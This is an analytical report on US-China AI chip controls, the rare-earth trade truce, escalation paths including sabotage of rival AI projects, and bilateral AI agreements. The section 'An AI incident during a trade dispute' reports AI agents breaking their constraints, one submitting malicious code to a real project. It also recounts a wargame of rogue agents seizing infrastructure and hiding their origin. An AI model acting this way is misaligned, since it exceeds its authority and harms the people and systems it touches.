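Estimates of smuggling look even further apart. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's computing power, while the Institute for Progress forecasts a smuggled share of 7% at the end of 2027. The two may be compatible. If 2.8 million rented chips are 32% of the 2027 total, that total is about 8.8 million, of which 7% is about 610,000. On those numbers, the smuggled stock stays roughly flat while the rented stock nearly triples, so rental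 was the bigger loophole for Washington to close.

Rented chips also matter more than their share suggests, because Chinese companies use them for the hardest work. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese replacements are weaker, with Garcia Herrero putting Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. Their makers also compete with phone and car chip designers for factory capacity.

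How much China loses depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can use at home or abroad. If Washington lets Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 by 2030. If Washington enforces the new rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17 to 1 if China's chip production grows slowly, but 5 to 1 if it grows fast.

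Other countries will bear some of the cost. Garcia Herrero estimates that at least 32% of working data centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries depends on Chinese owners or tenants. The region's banks are the largest known lenders to its data centre industry.

### Beijing's answer

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with its new curbs on remote access to AI chips, but it also asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The ministry said the rule broke the agreements between Trump and Xi, though the published terms of the truce do not mention remote access. It may have been referring to the implicit American promise of June 2025 to add no new export controls, which CSIS described, or to something Trump told Xi in private.

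Washington went ahead with the rule, which took effect on 19 November, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List. The next day Beijing extended the suspension of its mineral ban, which would otherwise have returned three days later. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet the pledge from May.

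The Straits Times wrote that the extension brought the minerals into line with the parts of the truce that expire on 10 January, but the dates match only roughly. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the new suspension runs from 28 November to 27 January 2027, so the mineral ban would return 17 days after the rest of the truce lapsed.

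The ministry appears to have arrived at the odd date of 27 January by applying its September formula to one more deadline. It had already extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by two months, from 10 November to 10 January, and the same extension moves 27 November to 27 January. This suggests that officials had settled on the extension before the remote access rule came out. Even so, they could have let the ban return, and they chose not to.

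### Why did Beijing hold back?

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Waiting makes sense because the rule doesn't require licences for existing data centres until February, and nobody yet knows whether the bureau will grant them. Garcia Herrero suggests watching chip rental prices, Malaysia's imports of servers and licence approvals for Chinese tenants.

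But in December 2024 Beijing responded to a chip rule within a day, before anyone could judge its enforcement. By November 2026, unlike in 2024, China had a truce to lose. The affiliates rule has been dormant since November 2025, and restoring the mineral ban would have given Washington an excuse to revive that rule. This is an inference, since no Chinese official has given it as the reason, but it explains the difference between the two cases better than patience alone.

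Trust between the leaders is a more doubtful explanation. Zhou remarked that different American agencies have "different practices", which implies that Beijing could blame the rule on one agency and appeal to Trump. But BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The council advises the president and the Treasury runs the trade talks, so this rule is even harder to blame on rogue hawks than the affiliates rule was.

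Trump could still soften a rule that his own advisers wrote, as he did with the H20 restriction. He also lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and the company reinstated him on 23 November. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this a "huge victory" for China, because Huang is a leading advocate of selling chips to the country. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the mineral extension before then but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. The Straits Times found no evidence linking the extension to Huang's return.

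Xi also has domestic reasons for calm. He is preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he is likely to win a fourth term, and is preoccupied with a purge of senior officials. This may well make him more cautious with the United States in general, but it has not stopped him from withholding some rare earths from Japan.

The same case counts against the idea that Beijing held back for fear of driving customers to other suppliers. Clayton and colleagues' model does predict that a dominant seller gains by promising restraint, but a seller who wanted to reassure buyers would promise it for years. Beijing is offering two months at a time while it cuts off a neighbour, so American manufacturers have good reason to keep building stockpiles.

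Another explanation came from Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, who told The Straits Times he thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute from affecting the trade truce, while holding on to a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip move went further. The mineral deadline works this way. Waiting has a drawback for Beijing, because a ban in January will hurt less than one in November if buyers use the time to stock up. Beijing's willingness to accept this suggests that it values the truce for its own sake, as well as for the chance to retaliate later.

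China's restraint in November therefore seems to have come mainly from uncertainty about the rule's effect and from the value of the measures the truce suspends. Hope of a deal with Trump probably helped. The party congress and the fear of substitution explain less, because neither stopped Beijing from pressuring Japan.

### Did either side deter the other?

China's restraint does not show that it deterred the United States. Washington imposed the most important chip rule of Trump's second term eleven days before the mineral ban was due to return. Beijing made its explicit threat a day after the rule appeared, too late to prevent it. In the deterrence condition, v was large because the rule covered perhaps a quarter of China's computing power, and r was modest because the first gallium ban had done limited damage.

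The threat may have delayed the rule. American officials were weighing the rule in August but issued it only after the September summit, and after China renewed the suspension of its rare earth controls on 9 November. But the election and the Megaspeed scandal explain the November date at least as well. Days before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

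Chinese pressure could still weaken enforcement. Officials can approve licences for Chinese tenants, or neglect to check who the tenants are, without publicly withdrawing anything. Rhodium Group expects Washington to end up on a muddled middle course, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation. If the bureau grants many such licences in early 2027, plausible reasons will include Beijing's threat and the revenue of American cloud companies.

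Deterrence may have worked better in the opposite direction. If Beijing left the truce intact because it feared that Washington would reinstate the suspended affiliates rule, then the threat of a US control prevented a Chinese move in another domain.

### What could end the truce

Several deadlines fall close together in the winter of 2026–27.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
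| End of 2026 | The US Trade Representative expects to finish the overcapacity investigation |
| 10 January 2027 | Tariff relief and the pause in China's October 2025 rare earth controls expire |
| 19 January | Public comments on the remote access rule close |
| 27 January | The suspension of China's mineral ban expires |
| 17 February | Data centres that already serve Chinese customers must have licences |

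As of 5 December, the Miami meeting had not taken place and neither government had announced a further extension. Another short extension would be the easiest outcome, because each side can renew its suspensions by publishing a notice. If they do nothing, the suspended measures return automatically.

The overcapacity investigation is the most likely source of a new tariff dispute. The Supreme Court's February ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs left Washington with less to threaten if the truce collapsed, and a finding under Section 301 would give it a sounder legal basis for new tariffs. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the total rate on Chinese goods would stay within the level already agreed. Beijing may still object, since it would see the court's ruling as a cut and any replacement tariff as an increase.

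Congress could do more lasting damage to the bargain. Members have proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on rented computing power into law, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China. The STOP Shells Act targets the shell companies that help blacklisted firms evade the rules. If Congress enacted something like the affiliates rule, Trump could no longer suspend it in return for rare earths, and the central exchange of the Busan deal would end.

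Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again under Democratic majorities, and would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The Nvidia affair has kept Congress's attention on the subject. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News, and lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating.

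## How could a dispute over AI escalate beyond trade?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has responded to a chip control or a mineral ban with military force. Even in October 2025, when each threatened the other with serious economic harm, they kept to tariffs, licences, port fees and company investigations. The next dispute could go further in several ways. Many of the early steps have already happened, and the evidence for them is fairly good, but the evidence for a step from economic to military action is thin.

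### From mineral bans to military readiness

Weapons contain small amounts of Chinese minerals that their makers cannot easily replace. Dysprosium helps electric motors in the F-35 fighter withstand heat, and yttrium is used in jet engines, precision lasers and high-frequency radar (Matthews, 2025, *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy*). China began requiring export licences for both in April 2025.

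Beijing is already withholding such materials from the American military, under a ban that the Busan truce left in place. Whether the ban has slowed weapons production is less clear. Yttrium is clearly scarce outside China, judging by its price, but Matthews names no weapon that reached the armed forces late, and the best-documented stoppages of 2025 were at car plants.

A shortage becomes a military concern when officials think it could weaken their ability to fight. Matthews cites an American intelligence estimate that China can build more than 200 times as much shipping as the United States, and he expects China to replace munitions much faster in a long war. He fears that Washington could see mineral restrictions as an existential threat to its military primacy. The Pentagon already treats them as a defence problem, but so far it has responded with money, such as its price guarantee for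 MP Materials.

Matthews thinks a trade war is unlikely to start a military one directly, though it could make both sides more willing to take risks. For example, if both governments expected American missile stocks to be low in two years, Beijing might plan to press Taiwan then, and Washington might want a confrontation sooner. This is speculation, and no public record shows either government planning this way.

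Stockpiling could interrupt this sequence at little cost. Arms makers use far less of these metals than carmakers do, and even a stockpile covering every country outside China would cost $200 million a year by the IEA's figure, about 0.02% of a US defence budget of around $1 trillion.

### Third countries and Taiwan

Both governments already press others to take sides, including Japan, Hanwha and the Southeast Asian countries that host rented chips. Matthews points out that licensing lets China tailor its restrictions to particular countries to discourage them from helping the United States. The Nexperia case showed how quickly both sides' rules can hurt a country at once.

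The danger grows if a government's dependence on trade starts to determine its choices in a military crisis. Two recent exercises suggest how that might happen. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a war game in which China's early aim in a crisis over Taiwan was to keep South Korea out of an American-led alliance. Its conclusion was that Beijing would probably offer Seoul economic benefits, since South Korea depends on China for coal and critical minerals, rather than have North Korea raise tensions, as many analysts expect. Szatkowski and Manea (2025) describe an exercise that the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels ran in November 2025, in which European decision-makers faced a Taiwan crisis set in 2028 and 2029 while Russia was also pressuring Europe. Economic exposure to China was one of the main constraints on them, along with limited military capacity and reliance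 on American protection.

In both cases, economic pressure works by keeping countries out of a conflict. It could still make war more likely, because Beijing would have less to fear from attacking if it expected America's allies to stay neutral.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is central to disputes over both chips and territory. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race for advanced AI would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. Coercion might not look like war at first. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), which reports on an exercise held with a Taipei research centre that summer, describes a campaign of disinformation and cyber intrusions, possibly followed by selective interference with fuel shipments. It judges that China's goal would be "exhaustion, not escalation". *Trump's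 Taiwan Gamble* (2026) argues that, as a result, American credibility now requires Washington to show both that it is willing to fight off an invasion and that it would bear the costs of breaking a blockade for as long as one lasted.

Allies are less likely to give way if they have something to gain by holding firm. *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* (Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which one of the most effective American moves was to offer allies more trade and investment. Washington has recently put tariffs on most of its allies. Beijing's tactics can also backfire. In the same simulation, it offered Europe trade incentives while hinting that it might support Russia's war in Ukraine, and Europe responded by backing Taiwan more strongly.

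### Sabotage by a state that fears losing the AI race

Some researchers expect AI to match humans at most cognitive tasks, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then to far exceed them, becoming superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which no state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI because all know that rivals would sabotage the project. Critics dispute each of the argument's premises.

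A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might develop weapons fast enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents and dominate them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that there may be no sudden jump in capabilities, that China could steal a leading model, and that states could probably harden their nuclear forces. They put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a short lead could become huge through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

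A dispute over AI could escalate to war if a rival would rather risk war than be dominated. Rendall and colleagues doubt this for now, because policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an ostensibly harmless activity, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage can also be deterred. The 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Beijing might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that norms will change as governments grasp the stakes. Their closest precedent is American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

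Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would work. They say that leading AI projects need huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney object that developers could spread training over many sites or rebuild after an attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable.

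Each side may find it hard to tell when to act. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps, and a rival may see little of what happens inside a laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full automation of AI research as the red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has objected that such a process could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They add that deterrence can survive some ambiguity, since nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear reply. Full automation could still be hard to spot because it may come gradually. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

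The most serious difficulty with deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage may be that a state that halts its programme loses roughly what sabotage would take from it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this point in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. Suppose success is worth 100 and the rival would sabotage the project with probability 0.8. If the state would lose only the project, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average and halting is worth nothing, so the state races. To deter it, sabotage must cause a further loss, c, such as the money sunk in a wrecked data centre. Racing is then worth 20 − 0.8c, which is negative only when c is above 25. This assumes that the rival halts too. If it does not, halting means being dominated, and racing looks better still.

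Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state determined to keep racing. Escalating sabotage would slow the project and force the state to spend money on protection, and pressing on would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one that mutual threats would produce a stable peace.

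Formal models point to the same weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability π, costs I to mount, and brings a disaster of size D if it fails. It becomes worthwhile only if victory is worth more than:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

In one model, the more damage a war would do, the more a state must stand to gain from victory before it will fight. With other values held constant, doubling the damage from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the required gain from 1,020 to 2,020, which makes war less likely. But when the model is applied to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), fear of catastrophe restrains neither state, because waiting does nothing to reduce the risk if the rival goes ahead. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models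 the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the model predicts that they will sabotage each other. These results depend on the payoffs the modellers choose, so they show how a race could go wrong but not that this one will.

Exercises give some evidence of how people react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario, in which participants advised on the American response to the development of an AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military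 action to stop the leader.

Hendrycks and Khoja count blocking hardware supplies as a way of disrupting an AI project, so Beijing could already see American chip controls as a mild form of sabotage. China has more reason to fear falling permanently behind as the controls become more effective. If China also lost the chance to steal or disrupt the leading country's AI work, it would have few options short of force.

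Several researchers look for ways to avoid escalation that do not depend on threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how Washington could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Such assurance is hard to provide because a state's intentions could change once it has overwhelming power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines mutual restraint and assurance with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely mainly on making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Resilience requires less trust than the other measures, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, whatever the rival promises.

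### An AI incident during a trade dispute

An AI system could also cause harm that nobody ordered. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on two incidents in the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems break rules meant to constrain them. One involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. In the other, an AI agent being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute submitted malicious code to a real software project. The operators were identifiable in both cases, but a harmful system that nobody could trace to an operator would be much more dangerous during a dispute between two governments.

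In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency", participants played the president's senior security advisers responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to a companion RAND report, AI had also taken control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it. Wildeford and Delaney explain that this could be difficult because an AI system could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and a swarm of agents might have no clear operator.

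A trade dispute makes misattribution more likely even if the forensic evidence is the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators find traces that are three times as likely if Beijing ordered an attack as if it did not. In a calm year, American officials might have put the chance of such an order at 10% beforehand, and the traces should raise their estimate to 25%. If they had started at 40% because Beijing had just threatened countermeasures, the same traces should raise it to 67%. Officials could reason correctly in both cases and retaliate only in the second.

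There is evidence that incidents happen and that blame can be hard to assign, but neither government is known to have retaliated against the other for an AI system's unauthorised act. Economic measures would be a tempting first response because officials can impose them quickly and withdraw them if the accusation proves wrong. But the accused government would see them as an unprovoked attack on its trade. Developers could help stop the escalation early by keeping good logs and reporting incidents quickly, and a channel for the two governments to exchange these reports before either retaliates could also help.

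### Does losing trade lead to war?

Liberal scholars have generally held that trade discourages war because fighting would destroy it. Realists reply that dependence makes a country vulnerable and may tempt it to seize what it needs. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, they have reason to keep the peace, but if they expect to lose it, they may prefer to fight before their country declines.

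In a roundtable on Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War*, McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) discuss his example of a country that raises its output from 100 to 110 by trading. If its partner later cuts it off, output falls to 85 because the economy has specialised. Its true dependence is the gap of 25, but liberals count only the gain of 10 and realists only the loss of 15. Patrick Shea objected that the country could adapt and return to 100. Copeland answered that this would be little comfort if its rivals had meanwhile reached 120 or 130.

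He tested the theory on 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, he found that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them. Benjamin Fordham pointed out that such a sample leaves out rivals who stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If trade helped keep those countries from fighting, the method would miss it. The book can therefore show that fear of lost trade contributed to many wars, but not how often that fear ends in war.

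Statistical tests do not settle the question either. The studies in Copeland's survey mostly measure current trade, and Shea argued that a real test would need to measure expected trade. Copeland replied that leaders' expectations are impossible to measure accurately because nobody surveys them, so scholars have to use stand-ins. One study uses tariffs, assuming that a country facing high tariffs will expect to lose more trade. The two also disagreed over whether the data can separate the effects of trade from those of democracy, since each encourages the other. Copeland thinks the best evidence lies in historical documents, but historians will not have those for present-day China for a long time.

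In *When Trade Leads to War*, published in August 2022, Copeland (2022) applied the theory to Taiwan. He wrote that China relied on the island for more than 90% of its high-tech chips, and that if Chinese officials suspected Washington would cut off that supply, they might decide to take the island before they fell behind. He advised President Biden to reassure Beijing that it would keep getting Taiwanese chips, even if it couldn't buy the Dutch machines needed to make its own. That October, Washington restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan.

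China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which losing a vital technology soon leads to war. Copeland could fairly answer that China's expectations never collapsed, because it could still buy less advanced chips, rent the best ones abroad or smuggle them, and build up its own industry. He also noted that an invasion might destroy the chip plants. But nobody can observe China's expectations, so the theory can be made to fit almost any outcome.

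### The oil embargo of 1941

The best-known case of economic pressure followed by war is the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941 Japan, already at war in China, occupied southern Indochina, putting its forces within reach of Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Washington froze Japanese assets and stopped oil sales, which cut off 80% of Japan's oil. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), the United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. Japan's leaders would not give up their empire, and they believed that delay would weaken their position. They decided to seize the Indies, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect that campaign.

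Record concludes that the embargo provoked Japan instead of deterring it, and that economic sanctions can amount to an act of war. He also argues that Japanese aggression was the root cause of the war and that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. On his account, the embargo influenced when and where the war began more than whether it happened.

Historians disagree more about American intentions. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from just after the First World War, in which Washington had coordinated Japan's economic vulnerabilities. Dan Reiter, in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, argues against some scholars that Roosevelt meant to deter and coerce Japan rather than provoke it. An article in the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine criticises writers who claim that Roosevelt goaded Japan into war to get into the European one. Copeland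 thinks Roosevelt kept up the sanctions because Japan would have used renewed oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, just when Soviet forces had to hold off Hitler. If so, Roosevelt accepted a war in the Pacific to avoid a worse outcome.

The US oil embargo on Japan is a limited comparison for chip controls. An army burns its oil and must replace it, while a chip keeps working after the supply stops, though it falls behind newer ones. Japan could hope to capture oil wells and keep them running, but chip factories would be much harder to capture intact and keep supplied. Japan also knew what Washington wanted and found it unacceptable, whereas Beijing doesn't know what would get the chip controls lifted. Deterrence has a similar flaw in both cases, because the target could not expect relief on terms it would accept.

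### What wargames add

The MIT simulation provides one of the fullest published accounts of how economic and military moves might combine. Economists, former officials, business leaders and regional experts played it in June 2023, using a scenario set from 2025 to 2027. In the scenario, Taiwan has elected a president who favours a separate identity, and Beijing responds with military exercises and customs rules that disrupt the island's trade. The American team was told to prepare economic responses and avoid military conflict.

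| Year in the game | Economic moves | Moves at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Washington raises pressure with tariffs and financial sanctions; Beijing restricts industrial inputs, including chemicals for medicines | Chinese exercises near Taiwan's ports |
| 2026 | Washington freezes some Chinese bank assets and restricts high-tech exports; Japan bans sales of high-tech equipment to China | Japan's coast guard escorts Japanese ships to Taiwan |
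| 2027 | Beijing offers a settlement under which Taiwan would hand over customs data, and considers much harsher export bans | The American coalition backs military escorts if Chinese sanctions and customs rules continue |

Gilboy and Heginbotham stress how often the teams misread each other. Beijing's sale of American financial assets may have been defensive, but it added to the impression that China was on the attack. By the end of the third year, China's economy was 11% smaller than it would have been without the crisis, America's 4% smaller and Taiwan's 32% smaller. It was unclear whether the conflict would turn military or Taiwan would concede.

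After the first year of the simulation, the Chinese team had few ways left to hurt the United States without harming China at least as much. The suspension of the affiliates rule in 2025 suggests that Beijing had more leverage than the simulation gave it. Other parts of the simulation were accurate. For example, the American team was caught off guard when China cut off basic materials, much as the White House seems to have been two years later.

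The Taiwan exercises of 2025 and 2026 start with a crisis over the island, so they can show how economic measures affect such a crisis but not whether a dispute over chips would cause one. CSIS ran a blockade game 26 times, and its *Report Launch* describes an opening in which Xi is already set on changing Taiwan's status and Chinese coast guard and militia crews are boarding merchant ships. Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Taiwan's Resilience* describes a Taiwanese exercise set in 2030 whose seven moves included export controls and a response on semiconductors and AI, but these came during a larger campaign of Chinese pressure.

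### Could economic retaliation be a safer outlet?

The opposing view is that trade measures replace force. A government that wants to punish a rival or satisfy angry citizens can ban exports without killing anyone, and can lift the ban later. When China fell out with Japan over Taiwan in late 2025, Japan faced a shortage of rare earths rather than an attack. In October 2025 the United States and China made alarming economic threats and settled within three weeks. Shea finds some support even in 1941, when the oil embargo led Japan to moderate its behaviour towards the Soviet Union and return to talks with Washington before it chose war.

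Trade retaliation may well be a safe substitute for force in the first few rounds, but later rounds weaken a deterrent to war. Trade discourages war partly because both sides would lose it, and every ban leaves less to lose. Suppose a war would cost China 100 units of trade with the United States and its allies. If earlier rounds of retaliation have already destroyed 40, war now threatens only the remaining 60.

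After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing held large military exercises but restricted little more than farm trade with Taiwan. Copeland notes that it carefully left Taiwanese chips alone. If economic measures were simply a milder substitute for military ones, Beijing should have used them more freely. It seems to have been less willing to risk its chip supply than to fire missiles near the island.

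Researchers could test the two views by comparing the dates of trade measures with records of military activity around Taiwan. If economic retaliation is a substitute for military pressure, that pressure should fall, or at least not rise, when Beijing retaliates economically. If Copeland is right, military pressure should rise as Chinese leaders come to expect less access to chips and markets. A simple comparison would mislead, though, because worsening relations could increase both trade measures and military activity.

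Events that changed trade for reasons unrelated to China policy would make a better test. One is the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026, which struck down Trump's tariffs on a question of American law. If expectations about trade drive military behaviour, Chinese pressure on Taiwan should have eased a little afterwards, unless Beijing assumed that new tariffs would follow. The remote access rule could test the idea in the other direction, because it threatens one of China's main remaining sources of advanced computing power. If Washington enforces it and also finds the smugglers, Chinese leaders will have much more reason to expect a lasting loss than they had in 2022.

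## Can agreements on AI survive disputes over trade and chips?

On 16 November 2026 Washington issued its rule on rented AI chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The new dispute over chips did not prevent an agreement on AI, but this agreement, like every earlier one, required little of either side.

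### What have the two governments agreed?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said its delegation had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China). China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Beijing therefore brought the chip dispute into the first meeting. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

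Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's account included the same commitment. It required no change in US policy, because the 2022 nuclear posture review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop". The United States issued new chip export rules on 2 December, and China banned gallium exports to the United States the next day, but neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

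Trade negotiators took the next step. On 20 September 2026 Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) describes the talks without mentioning AI. Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue there "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington and endorsed a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together.

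| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
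| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' texts nearly match, which is unusual. They differ on the name because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to the Guangzhou news app Yangchengpai, and Chinese officials have kept saying "AI".

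The larger difference is over what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the summit ended, a Chinese spokesperson called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Neither official text includes that goal. In mid-November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, Beijing objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings, Jiemian News reported.

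The Shenzhen understanding rests mostly on what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules, since a drone that picks its own targets in an operation ordered by a general satisfies the third but breaks the first.

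The Chinese account is weaker still. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than as something the leaders agreed. The readout records only one joint commitment, an action plan for "strategic stability", which also appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent may well have described accurately what Trump and Xi said to each other, but a Chinese official who wanted to deny that a military rule exists could cite the readout. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the rule would work.

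### Did the dialogue meet in November, and does the channel work?

No public record shows that the dialogue met in November, and by 5 December neither government had reported a session. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November a Caixin caption still described the meeting as due that month. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the meeting to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

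It would be generous to count the leaders' own conversation as meeting the deadline, though Washington could argue that the September "dialogue" in New York was also part of a larger meeting. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had said the Shenzhen talks would focus on carrying out the trade deal. When He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, the Chinese side complained about new American trade restrictions, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI. Officials may have met quietly, or the Miami summit in December may count as the next exchange.

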